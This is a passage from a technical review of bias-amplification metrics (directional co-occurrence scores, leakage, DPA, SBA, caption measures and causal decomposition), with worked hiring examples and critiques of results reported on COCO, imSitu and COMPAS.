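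The new formula also corrects the scores for the invented datasets. In the dataset with three groups, group 1's rate does not change. Group 2 has a negative link to the label, and its rate falls from 0.20 to 0. Group 3 has a positive link, and its rate rises from 0.67 to 1. The attribute-to-task score is therefore (0 + 0.20 + 0.3333)/3 = 0.1778. In the dataset with one large and one small group, the large group's rate falls from 1/3 to 0 and the small group's rises from 2/3 to 1, so the score is (0.3333 + 0.3333)/2 = 0.3333 instead of −0.60. The task-to-attribute score is zero for both datasets because the model identifies every group correctly.

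Amplification in each direction needs a different fix, and reducing one can increase the other. Equalizer is a captioning model trained to use gendered words more accurately. For one picture, an older model wrote about a man selling bananas at a market. Equalizer correctly wrote "woman" but described her with an umbrella that was not there. Wang and Russakovsky found that Equalizer increased attribute-to-task amplification for some objects. They also question whether a model should guess gender at all, since one that writes "person" has no task-to-attribute amplification.

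### The link with the demographic parity gap

With two groups and one task, the attribute-to-task score is half the change in the signed demographic parity gap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the groups' rates in the labels, with p₁ the larger, and q₁ and q₂ their rates in the predictions. A group has a positive link with the label if its rate is above the overall rate. With two groups, only group 1 can meet this condition, so y is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. Then

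score = ½ · [(q₁ − p₁) − (q₂ − p₂)] = ½ · [(q₁ − q₂) − (p₁ − p₂)].

For Model B, the score is half of 0.20, or 0.10. Wang and colleagues left out the averaging over groups when they adapted the measure to science tests, so their scores are twice as large. Their average of 1.56 percentage points on the fourth test item would be 0.78 on the original scale.

A result from Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, confirms the identity on real data. They trained a decision tree on COMPAS records in which 55.8 percent of Black defendants and 41.6 percent of white defendants had reoffended. The tree predicted reoffending for 51.3 and 44.6 percent, respectively. The gap narrowed from 14.3 to 6.7 points, and half of that change, written as a proportion, is the score they report, −0.038.

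The identity implies that, for a single decision about two groups, the attribute-to-task score contains no more information than the parity gaps. Like them, it misses errors that cancel within a group. The identity holds only when the two groups' label rates differ. If the rates are equal, neither group has a positive link, and the score cannot detect a new disparity. With several tasks, the score is half the average change in the gaps, with each gap measured in the direction the training data favoured.

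No such identity holds for the error-rate gaps behind equalized odds. In the painting example, a model that labels 34 women as painting and one that labels 26 can each be wrong about four women and right about all the men. The first model's errors change only the women's false-positive rate, and the second's change only their true-positive rate. The two models have the same accuracy, but their attribute-to-task scores are +0.05 and −0.05.

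### Covering the person in the picture

To test whether the two directions separate real causes, Wang and Russakovsky trained a neural network to predict the objects and the person's gender in COCO pictures. They used the original pictures, pictures with noise over the person, and pictures with the person completely covered. The table gives means over five training runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

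| | Original | Noise over the person | Person covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Attribute-to-task | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Task-to-attribute | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

By the 2017 measure, hiding the person appears to increase bias, even though it reduces the influence of gender on the object predictions. The directional scores separate these two effects. The attribute-to-task score falls because the network has less information about gender to use when it predicts objects. The task-to-attribute score rises because the network must still predict gender and relies more on the objects to do so. The intervals for the two kinds of mask overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that complete covering has a stronger effect than noise.

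Later work supports this explanation. Tokas and colleagues repeated the test with a newer kind of network and 12 objects. As they hid more of the person, the task-to-attribute score rose from −0.023 to 0.060. Over the same steps, the share of the gender prediction that came from outside the person rose from 38 to 52 percent, according to a separate method that traces predictions back to pixels. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) compared unmasked pictures in which the person takes up more or less space. The attribute-to-task score rose with the size of the person, with a correlation of 0.89.

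The task-to-attribute scores in the table are much higher, but this does not show that task-to-attribute bias is the larger problem, because most objects are rare. Fewer than 1 in 300 pictures of men contain a keyboard, so the attribute-to-task change for keyboards can hardly be large. The task-to-attribute change, which is the change in men's share of the people with keyboards, is not limited by how rare keyboards are. Wang and Russakovsky advise comparing scores only within one direction and one dataset.

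### One threshold

Wang and Russakovsky also re-examined the predictions behind the original COCO result. The model had labelled 75.6 percent of the people as men, when 71.2 percent were. They moved the cut-off for predicting "man" until the predicted share matched the true one on a separate set of pictures. This lowered the 2017 measure from 0.040 to 0.001, while Zhao and colleagues' correction had lowered it only to 0.021.

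A rough calculation shows why one cut-off matters so much. The 2017 measure links 87 percent of the COCO objects to men. If men's share rose by 0.044 for every object, the score would rise by 0.044 for those objects and fall by as much for the other 13 percent, giving a mean of about 0.032, most of the original 0.040. So the model mainly predicted "man" too often, whatever the object, and the result is weak evidence that it exaggerated particular stereotypes.

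The original amplification was still real, because anyone using those predictions would have received the extra men, but this changes the remedy. It also does not show what happened to individual objects, since a mean of 0.001 may combine large increases and large decreases.

### Combinations of labels

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang extended both measures to combinations of labels, because a model can learn a link between a group and a combination that doesn't exist for any of the labels alone. In imSitu, men are the majority of people unloading things and the majority of people indoors, but women are the majority of people unloading things indoors. The men mostly unload packages outdoors, while the women unload laundry or dishes.

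To isolate the effect, researchers added white corner pixels as labels to pictures of handwritten digits and divided the digits into two groups. Each corner pixel appeared equally often in both groups, but certain pairs of pixels did not. This is possible because pictures with only one pixel of a pair can offset the imbalance in pictures with both. For instance, if group 1 has 32 of the 40 pictures with both pixels and 18 of the 60 with only the first, it has 50 of the 100 pictures with the first pixel. Group 1's share of one such pair rose from 0.80 in the training labels to 0.92 in the predictions, and its share of another rose from 0.80 to 0.99. The measures for single labels showed no amplification.

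The extension computes the change Δ for every combination m, including single labels, and reports two numbers. The first is the mean absolute change. For the version based on the 2017 measure it is

(1/|M|) · Σ |b̃(m, g) − b*(m, g)|,

where |M| is the number of combinations and the sum again covers only linked pairs. The directional version averages |Δ| over all groups and combinations. The second number is the variance of Δ. A low variance means that the changes were similar across combinations. A high one can mean that a few combinations changed a great deal or that some rose while others fell.

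They use absolute values so that opposite changes don't cancel. In another experiment with digits, one pixel's score rose by 0.61 and another's fell by 0.60, so the 2017 measure was about zero. They also argue that a negative value isn't always good. Women are 52 percent of the people typing in the imSitu training pictures, and a model that lowers this share may be underrepresenting them in an office activity. With absolute values, the ideal score is clearly zero.

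But the result then no longer distinguishes an increase in bias from a decrease. Tokas and colleagues point out that the indicator y drops out of the directional formula, since |Δ| = |−Δ|. Their COMPAS model narrowed the gap, yet its new score is +0.038 instead of −0.038. The hiring example has the same problem.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women hired | 60, 40 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
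| 2017 measure | 0 | +0.10 | no value | −0.10 |
| Attribute-to-task | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Attribute-to-task, absolute | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Model B doubled the gap and Model D closed it, but their absolute scores are equal.

The loss of the sign matters for the paper's main results. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang trained networks on COCO, imSitu and CelebA, a collection of portraits that they divided by hair colour. Before training, they repeated pictures until each label on its own was about equally common in every group. They report both signed and absolute means, multiplied by 100, for the version based on the 2017 measure. Half the sum of the two means is the part due to increases, and half the difference is the part due to decreases.

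| | Signed mean | Absolute mean | From increases | From decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | −16.3 | 21.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| imSitu | −2.4 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| CelebA | −8.4 | 23.1 | 7.4 | 15.8 |

Decreases outweighed increases in all three datasets, and in COCO they made up 87 percent of the total. Calling 21.9 "bias amplification" is misleading because most of it comes from links that weakened or reversed.

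Chance probably accounts for part of this. A combination that occurs only a few times in the training data can easily have a lopsided share by luck, and its share in new pictures will then tend to be closer to the average. Combinations are rarer than single labels, so their shares are noisier, which may also help explain why they changed more. In imSitu, the absolute mean was 18.0 for combinations and 1.3 for single labels.

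Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also tested five methods for reducing bias. One of them, which removes some training pictures to balance the rest, brought the single-label score on COCO from −0.6 to 0.3 but raised the score for combinations from 14.5 to 17.2. They take this as a sign that methods aimed at single labels can make combinations worse. But the score for combinations is absolute, so it shows only that the predictions moved further from the training shares. They recommend reporting signed and absolute values together, which would show whether the method amplified the bias in combinations.

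### Scaled Bias Amplification and rare groups

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang give every combination the same weight, however rare it is. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, object that a few rare combinations can then dominate the result. They also object to using the training data as the reference when the test data differ from them. Their alternative, Scaled Bias Amplification (SBA), compares predictions with the true labels of the same test pictures:

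SBA = (1/(|G|·|M|)) · Σ w(m) · |pred(g, m) − act(g, m)|, with w(m) = 1/√(n(m) + ε).

Here act(g, m) is group g's share of the test pictures with label m, pred(g, m) is the corresponding share in the predictions, and n(m) is the number of test pictures with label m. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Their main evidence comes from coloured digits. In the training pictures, the colours matched the digits in 90, 95 or 99 percent of cases, so a network could guess the digit from the colours. At 99 percent, an ordinary network classified 25.5 percent of test pictures correctly, while one trained with their method, GMBM, classified 74.6 percent correctly.

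| Share of matching colours | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination measure, ordinary network | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| Combination measure, GMBM | 16.7 | 12.4 | 26.7 |
| SBA, ordinary network | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| SBA, GMBM | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

GMBM looks much worse than the ordinary network at 99 percent by the combination measure, because that measure uses the training data as its reference. A network that classifies the digits correctly reproduces the shares in the test pictures, which are far from the shares in the training pictures. SBA ranks the two networks sensibly because it uses the test labels. However, Wang and Russakovsky had already computed their changes on the test data and used the training data only to decide the direction of each link.

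The claim that SBA is stable for rare groups has less support. Dwivedi and colleagues say the weights stop noisy estimates for rare labels from dominating, but SBA gives rare labels larger weights. A share estimated from 10 pictures varies by chance about ten times as much as one estimated from 1,000. SBA also gives the share from 10 pictures ten times the weight, so its noise counts about a hundred times as much.

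They also cite SBA's low variance across groups and labels, but SBA's scores are far smaller than the combination measure's. At 99 percent, the variance for GMBM was 0.258 under SBA and 857 under the combination measure. If each variance is in the squared units of its mean, the standard deviation is 1.6 times the mean for SBA and 1.1 times for the combination measure, so SBA's scores are more spread out relative to their mean. The experiment also did not vary how rare a label was in the test data, the only place where rarity affects the weights.

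A simpler remedy from the same paper, leaving out pairs that occur too rarely in the training data, is better supported. On COCO, this lowered the variance of the combination measure for GMBM from 625 to 1.7 and the mean from 7.9 to 0.7. However, a minimum count removes small minorities from the audit.

SBA also depends on the size of the test set. For Model B, men's share of the people hired rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and women's falls by the same amount. The weight is 1/√100 = 0.1, so SBA is 0.01. With 20,000 applicants and the same hiring rates, the weight would be 0.01 and SBA would be only 0.001. An auditor could therefore make any model look better by collecting more data. Like the other absolute measures, SBA gives Models B and D the same score.

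### Reporting each pair

Besides taking absolute values, one can avoid cancellation by reporting a score for each pair of group and task, as Wang and Russakovsky suggest. They publish the scores for single objects in the COCO experiment. A few of these scores, in percentage points for the original pictures, show how much variation the average hides.

| | Attribute-to-task | Task-to-attribute |
|---|---|---|
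| Hot dog | +1.48 | +7.63 |
| Handbag | +0.44 | +7.88 |
| Bicycle | −0.23 | +13.58 |
| Truck | −0.27 | −13.33 |
| Sports ball | −1.44 | +3.41 |
| Mean over all objects | +0.09 | +2.67 |

The attribute-to-task mean of 0.09 is close to zero, but the changes for hot dogs and sports balls are about sixteen times as large and almost cancel. The identity with the parity gap implies that the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted a hot dog grew by almost 3 points.

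A maximal variant would report the largest positive score instead of the mean. Decreases elsewhere cannot offset that score, and unlike the largest absolute change, it doesn't count a narrowing gap as harm. But chance affects it more than the mean, because the highest score among 66 objects may belong to one with few pictures and an unusual training run. The task-to-attribute score for microwaves, for example, was −3.5 with an interval of ±5.3. The largest score is therefore informative only together with its interval and the number of pictures it is based on.

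If a full table is too long, separate totals for increases and decreases are a useful compromise. They show whether a small average reflects little change or large changes in opposite directions. They still give every label equal weight. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang suggest weighting labels by where the model will be used, so that tennis rackets would count for more at a sports ground than in a classroom.

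## Measuring bias by how well one label predicts another

Measures based on co-occurrence can fail on balanced data. Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of men and women for every labelled activity. The 2017 measure of Zhao and colleagues then has no linked pairs to add up, so it is zero whatever the model predicts. The task-to-attribute score is also always zero, because neither group has a positive link to any activity, and so any rise in men's share of an activity cancels against the equal fall in women's share.

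A model can treat men and women differently even when its training pictures show equal numbers of male and female cooks. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of children, who often appear in pictures of cooking but are not labelled. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across all the pictures, the model will then label too many women as cooking.

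### Leakage

Wang, Zhao and colleagues train an auxiliary model, the attacker, to predict from a picture's labels alone whether it shows a man or a woman. They don't have to choose in advance which links between labels and gender to examine. Leakage is the share of new pictures that the attacker classifies correctly. They train one attacker on the true labels and another on the predictions of the model under test. If leakage is higher for the predictions than for the true labels, the model may have amplified bias.

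The plain difference would flatter inaccurate models, because random errors hide information about gender. In the hiring record, an attacker that guesses "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected is right about 120 of the 200 applicants, or 60 percent. If someone reversed a random tenth of the labels, the attacker would be right only 58 percent of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore flip true labels at random until they are as accurate as the model's predictions, and then subtract:

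leakage amplification = λ_M − λ_D(a).

Here λ_M is the leakage of the predictions, a is the model's accuracy, and λ_D(a) is the leakage of the labels after enough of them are flipped to match that accuracy. Model B agrees with the recruiters on 90 percent of the applicants, and an attacker can correctly guess sex from its decisions 70 percent of the time. The flipped labels have a leakage of 0.58, so the model's leakage amplification is 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12, compared with 0.10 without the flipping.

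The tested networks predicted objects in COCO pictures and activities in imSitu pictures, but not gender. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score. The attackers were given equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. The table gives the attackers' success in percent and the amplification in percentage points.

| | True labels | Flipped labels | Predictions | Amplification |
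|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all pictures | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all pictures | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that balancing the labels removed most of their gender information but left the bias amplification almost unchanged, probably because the networks rely on unlabelled features.

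The accuracy step has a large effect on this comparison. Without it, the amplification on COCO would be 2.7 points for all pictures and 10.1 for the balanced ones, so balancing would seem to make things much worse. The leakage of the predictions fell with balancing, by 7 points on COCO and 2 on imSitu, so someone concerned with how much the final output reveals would see some benefit from balancing on COCO.

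The scores probably also overstate the amplification. The attackers received the true labels as yes-or-no values but the predictions as the network's raw numerical scores, which contain more detail. In imSitu, a picture has one true activity, but the network gives a score to every activity. A slightly higher score for "shopping" in pictures of women can help the attacker even if the network never predicts shopping. Giving both attackers yes-or-no values would show how much of the leakage remains in the network's decisions.

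Leakage and co-occurrence measures can also give different results for the same remedy. The correction by Zhao and colleagues nearly halved their own measure on COCO, but leakage amplification rose slightly, from 12.9 to 13.2 points. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the first network's internal representation, and the first is trained to prevent this. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while the F1 score fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively.

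### Directional Predictability Amplification

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) proposed Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA), a measure that, unlike leakage, separates the two directions from the previous section. They introduced it in *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable* and revised the paper in 2025 under the title *DPA*.

For the attribute-to-task direction, the attacker guesses the task label from the person's true group. Let Ψ_D be its success when the answers are the true labels, flipped to match the model's accuracy, and Ψ_M its success when the answers are the model's predictions. Then

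DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D).

In the task-to-attribute direction, the attacker guesses people's groups from their true task labels. The measure compares how accurately it guesses their true groups with how accurately it guesses the groups the model predicted. In both directions, the attacker's input stays the same and only the answers it tries to guess change, whereas with leakage the input changes instead.

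The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1 and makes it a relative measure, as HFM is. Tokas and colleagues want a given increase to count for more when the data had little bias to begin with. If bias rises from 0 to 0.05, DPA is 0.05/0.05 = 1. If it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, DPA is 0.05/1.85 = 0.027. (The paper's text gives about 0.06, which is close to the ordinary relative increase, 0.05/0.90.)

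However, a rise from 0 to 0.90 also scores 1. If zero means "no bias", every model that adds any bias to unbiased data gets the maximum score, so DPA cannot rank such models, even though Tokas and colleagues designed it for balanced data.

### Where the scale begins

This problem rarely arises in practice, because the attacker's success is not zero when there is no bias. Tokas and colleagues measured success as 1 divided by the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer. An attacker that can only guess at a fair coin toss has a cross-entropy of 0.69 and therefore a success of 1.44. Their software library, bias_amplification, can also measure success as accuracy, which is 0.5 for a coin toss.

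When bias is measured by accuracy, its smallest possible value is 0.50. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a DPA of 0.048, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.027. The first DPA is now less than twice the second, instead of 37 times as large.

The hiring models show a more serious consequence. In the table, Model A copies every label, and Model D changes the decisions for ten men and ten women. "Success" is the accuracy of the best possible attacker.

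| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women hired | 60, 40 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Success with flipped labels, both measures | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Guessing sex from the decision | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leakage amplification | 0 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Guessing the decision from sex | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DPA, attribute-to-task | 0 | +0.09 | +0.33 | −0.07 |

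Model C hires nobody, so an attacker can predict every decision without knowing the applicant's sex. Model C therefore has the strongest amplification of the four as measured by DPA. The result is even more extreme with the inverse cross-entropy, where DPA approaches 1 because a perfect attacker has a cross-entropy of zero.

### Equal rates but unequal numbers

Tokas and colleagues discuss a hiring dataset of 200 men and 100 women in which employers hired 25 percent of each group. Directional bias amplification detects no bias in these data because sex and hiring are independent. The predictability measure does, because an attacker is right 75 percent of the time by always guessing "rejected" and 67 percent of the time by always guessing "man."

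Neither attacker has learned anything about how employers treat men and women. The guess "rejected" is usually right because most applicants are rejected, and the guess "man" is usually right because most applicants are men. Men make up two thirds of the people hired (50 of 75) and two thirds of the people rejected. Someone who wants equal numbers of men and women among the people hired may still object to these data, but their objection would be to who applied.

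DPA can be the same for a model that hires men and women at equal rates and one that hires no women. Suppose two models trained on this dataset each hire 75 people and disagree with the labels about 50 of the 300 applicants. One hires 50 men and 25 women, which keeps both hiring rates at 25 percent. The other hires 75 men and no women. For both models, an attacker given an applicant's sex does best by always predicting "rejected", which is right 75 percent of the time. Flipping a sixth of the labels at random lowers the attacker's accuracy on the labels to 67 percent, so DPA is 0.083/1.417 = 0.06 for both models.

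The inverse cross-entropy does distinguish them, with scores of 0.06 and 0.18. But the model with equal rates still has a positive score, although neither the labels nor its predictions contain a disparity. This happens because flipping labels at random raises the hiring rate from 25 to 33 percent, which makes the outcome harder to guess, while the model's errors leave the rate at 25 percent.

A better zero point is the success of the best guess that ignores the other label. Subtracting it gives zero for Model C's decisions and for the 25 percent hiring data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues got the same result for leakage by using equal numbers of men and women. But after this subtraction, small chance differences have a large effect on DPA. For example, if the attacker beats the best guess by 0.002 with the labels and by 0.006 with the predictions, DPA is 0.5.

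### Tests on COCO and imSitu

Tokas and colleagues also used DPA in their masking experiment with COCO pictures, where task-to-attribute amplification should rise as the mask covers more of the person. On balanced pictures, the directional co-occurrence score stays at zero, as its formula requires, while DPA rises. This supports the claim that DPA can detect bias that co-occurrence measures miss. The experiment tests only whether DPA moves in the expected direction, not whether its size or zero point is right.

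Tokas and colleagues compared nine image-recognition networks on imSitu. As in the tests of HFM, they had no correct answer to compare with, so they made a reference ranking from concept-sensitivity scores. These estimate how strongly a network's output responds when its internal representation shifts towards a concept, in this case gender. They then ranked the networks by each bias measure and checked which ranking was closest to the reference. They conclude that DPA is the most reliable measure.

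All nine networks learned from the same pictures, so one that responds more to gender has plausibly added more bias. But sensitivity to gender is different from a disparity in predictions, since a network could, for instance, use gender to correct a stereotype. The sensitivity scores also depend on which example pictures represent the concept and which layer of the network the researchers examine.

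Nine networks is also a small sample. Two unrelated rankings of nine items have a rank correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in twenty, and comparing several measures makes it more likely that at least one will agree by chance. Even perfect agreement would not show that a positive score means a network added bias, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking.

### Captions

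The captions "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" contain the same gender and activity but differ in meaning. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, therefore adapted leakage to whole sentences. They replace words such as "woman" and "he" with a neutral marker and train an attacker to predict the person's gender from the rest of the caption. Their measure, LIC, is the attacker's score on a model's captions minus its score on human-written captions.

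The score counts the attacker's confidence when it is right and zero when it is wrong. An attacker that only guesses is right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so its score is 0.25, or 25 on the paper's scale. Human captions scored about 38 to 40, and captions from nine models scored 43 to 51. LIC was positive for all nine models, ranging from 3.7 to 11.8.

A version of Equalizer, the captioning model from the previous section, had the highest LIC. Equalizer's training reduced the model's gender errors from 12.9 to 7.7 percent but raised its LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the model adds other words associated with the gender it has recognised, even when the picture does not support them.

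LIC does not adjust for accuracy, and the least accurate of the nine models also had the lowest LIC. It does adjust for vocabulary, since people use more varied words than the models do. Before training the attacker on human captions, Hirota and colleagues replace every word that the model never uses with a single "unknown" marker. This can remove information. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) note that captions about a person changing a tire and a person changing a diaper become identical if the model uses neither noun. When they substituted the closest word in the model's vocabulary instead, the average score of the human captions rose from 0.67 to 0.71. A higher score for the human captions means a lower LIC, so the original method probably exaggerates amplification.

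Nair and colleagues also proposed a measure with two directions, Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC). It uses DPA's formula but replaces each Ψ with

ω = attacker's success × P(t)/P(a),

where P(t) is how often the captions mention an object t, and P(a) is the share of pictures that show group a. This is the attribute-to-task version, in which the attacker guesses gender from captions without gendered words. For the other direction, the attacker guesses the object from captions without the object's name.

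One test of whether the measures respond to language used human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. In the mildest version, 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women were lying on a bed rather than sitting on it. In the strongest, the numbers were 45 and 5. Measures that use only the gender and object showed no bias in any version. The DBAC attacker's score rose steadily from 0.64 to 0.89, close to the 60 to 90 percent accuracy that a person could achieve by guessing gender from the verb alone. LIC's score for the captions showed bias in every version but did not rise steadily with the imbalance.

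They then applied the masking test to BLIP, a captioning model. The table gives the share of the evidence for the person's gender or race that came from pixels outside the person, along with the bias scores multiplied by 100. DPA and DBAC are the task-to-attribute versions.

| | Original | Part of person hidden | Person hidden | Box around person hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: evidence outside person | 66.8% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
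| Gender: LIC | 11.3 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| Gender: DPA | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Gender: DBAC | 10.0 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Race: evidence outside person | 71.2% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 79.6% |
| Race: LIC | 1.1 | −11.8 | 2.1 | −5.3 |
| Race: DPA | −0.2 | 10.1 | −19.4 | −46.6 |
| Race: DBAC | 15.6 | 17.9 | 23.4 | 31.2 |

DBAC moves in the same direction as the pixel evidence for both gender and race. DPA does so for gender but moves sharply in the opposite direction for race, which is evidence that it isn't reliable for every kind of data.

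DBAC's attribute-to-task score has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how often a model mentions objects. If a model mentions an object half as often as people do and the attacker does equally well on both sets of captions, the score is (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1) = −0.33. All 13 models that Nair and colleagues tested had negative attribute-to-task scores, from −0.09 to −0.76. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, but less detailed captions would also produce negative scores.

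Some of the newest work does not use attackers. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) compared how often six recent models got men's and women's gender wrong in captions. When the models received no example captions, the error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points on both sets of pictures. This is weak evidence about added bias, because the comparison has no training captions as a baseline and leaves out gendered differences in the rest of the sentence.

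In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on biographies written by people as a baseline, then repeatedly on biographies it had generated itself. Their summary measure of the differences between men's and women's true-positive rates in predicting professions was 13.2 at baseline. When the model generated biographies by continuing real opening lines, the measure rose to 19.4 after five rounds. With another generation method, it peaked at 18.8 in round two and fell to 13.5 by round five. An attacker, meaning a model trained to predict gender, could test whether the generated biographies reveal gender more clearly than the human ones once names and pronouns are removed.

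### The choice of attacker

Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe measured leakage as a lower bound on the true leakage, because a better attacker might guess gender where the one used fails. Amplification is measured as the difference between two such bounds, so it can be too high or too low, as with the two approximate distances in HFM. If an attacker finds patterns more easily in a model's regular output than in untidy human labels, the model will appear to amplify bias.

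When Wang, Zhao and colleagues varied the attacker's size and the amount of its training data, the leakage of the COCO predictions ranged from 68.5 to 71.0 percent. This 2.5-point range is small compared with an amplification of 9.9 points, but they did not report the same test for the true labels. Changing the attacker can have a larger effect for captions. The attacker's language encoder turns a sentence into numbers, and with three different encoders, LIC for the captioning model NIC was 3.7, 1.9 and −0.8. NIC had the lowest score and Equalizer the highest with every encoder, so the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the scores.

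Tokas and colleagues report that DPA depends less on the attacker than leakage amplification does. This is partly because DPA's formula cancels out any change that multiplies both Ψ_M and Ψ_D by the same number, though not a change that affects only one of them. Nair and colleagues found that DBAC varied 60 to 85 percent less than LIC across encoders, on average. They measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which makes any score whose average is near zero look unstable. For one captioning model, LIC's standard deviation was 32.5 times its mean, so its average was almost zero. Reporting the plain standard deviation as well would make the comparison fairer.

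### What one number leaves out

Wang and Russakovsky object that leakage uses many labels at once, so it cannot be broken down to find the cause. An amplification of 10 points on COCO could come from handbags, sports balls or small changes in all the objects. Leakage also doesn't show whom the change favours. If a model hires 40 men and 60 women, an attacker can guess a hire's sex correctly 60 percent of the time, the same rate as for recruiters who hired 60 men and 40 women.

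Using many labels at once also lets an attacker learn links that exist only for combinations of labels, such as the one between women and unloading things indoors. An auditor can keep this advantage and recover some detail by training the attacker on all the labels, then removing one label at a time and retraining it. A large drop in success means the removed label carries information the others lack. If two labels carry the same information, such as "skis" and "snow", removing either one changes little, so the auditor has to remove them together.

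## Causal splitting of a disparity into inherited and added parts

An attacker's success can show that a model's predictions differ between men and women, but not how the difference arises. Recruiters may hire fewer women because they prefer men, because fewer women have a doctorate, or because the women who apply are younger. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) separates these causes. For each cause, it also separates the disparity already in the recorded outcomes from the disparity that appears when software turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions.

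### Three routes from sex to hiring

They start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The direct route is an arrow from sex to the outcome. The indirect route runs through mediators, which are variables that sex may influence, such as education. The confounded route, which they call "spurious", runs through variables such as age, which sex does not cause but which may differ between the men and women in the data.

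Adding numbers to their hiring example shows how to measure each route. Half of the women and 70 percent of the men have a doctorate. Recruiters hire 60 percent of the women with a doctorate and 10 percent of the women without one. For men, the rates are 70 and 20 percent. The method compares four hiring rates.

| | Hiring rate |
|---|---|
| r₀: women as they are | 0.35 |
| r₁: women if recruiters treated them as men | 0.45 |
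| r₂: women if they also had the education they would have had as men | 0.55 |
| r₃: men as they are | 0.55 |

The direct effect is r₁ − r₀ = 0.10, the indirect effect is r₂ − r₁ = 0.10, and the confounded effect is r₃ − r₂ = 0, because the example has no confounders. Together they make up the demographic parity gap of 0.20. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the last two effects with the opposite sign and subtract them, which gives the same total.)

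Nobody can observe r₁ or r₂, so an auditor has to calculate them. If the diagram is right, each of the four rates equals

r = Σ P(y | x, z, w) · P(w | x′, z) · P(z | x″),

where the sum runs over all values of the confounders z and mediators w. Here x is the sex to which the recruiters respond, x′ is the sex that shapes the applicants' education, and x″ is the sex of the people whose ages and other confounders enter the sum. For r₁, x is "man" and the other two are "woman".

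### What a cut-off adds

Many classifiers first calculate a score S, the estimated probability of the favourable label, and then compare it with a cut-off t. Plečko and Bareinboim define the margin complement as the decision minus the score behind it:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S,

where 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise.

Suppose recruiters hired 51 percent of men and 49 percent of women, and a model's only input is each applicant's sex. Its best score is 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman. A cut-off of 0.5 selects all the men and none of the women, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 1. The margin complement is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, a difference of 0.98, which equals the added bias.

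The scores in this example are perfectly accurate, and no other rule based on sex would make fewer errors. Cut-offs probably also contributed to the bias amplification in Foulds and colleagues' COMPAS decisions and in the COCO predictions. But a cut-off can narrow a gap. If every man scores 0.9 and every woman 0.6, the model hires everyone and the gap of 0.3 disappears.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues had described the effect two years earlier in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), using an example with a less direct link to sex. In it, 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women have a mathematics degree, and the rest have one in statistics. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and statisticians 49 percent. The gap between men and women is 0.012 in the test results and 0.6 in the best yes-or-no predictions. To see how common this is, they generated 1,000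 random causal models in which a useful feature was related to the sensitive attribute. The best yes-or-no predictor widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 20 percent of them.

### The theorem and why it holds

The main result of *Mind the Gap* applies this split to every route. For the yes-or-no predictor that makes the fewest errors,

gap in decisions = direct(Y) + direct(M) + indirect(Y) + indirect(M) + confounded(Y) + confounded(M),

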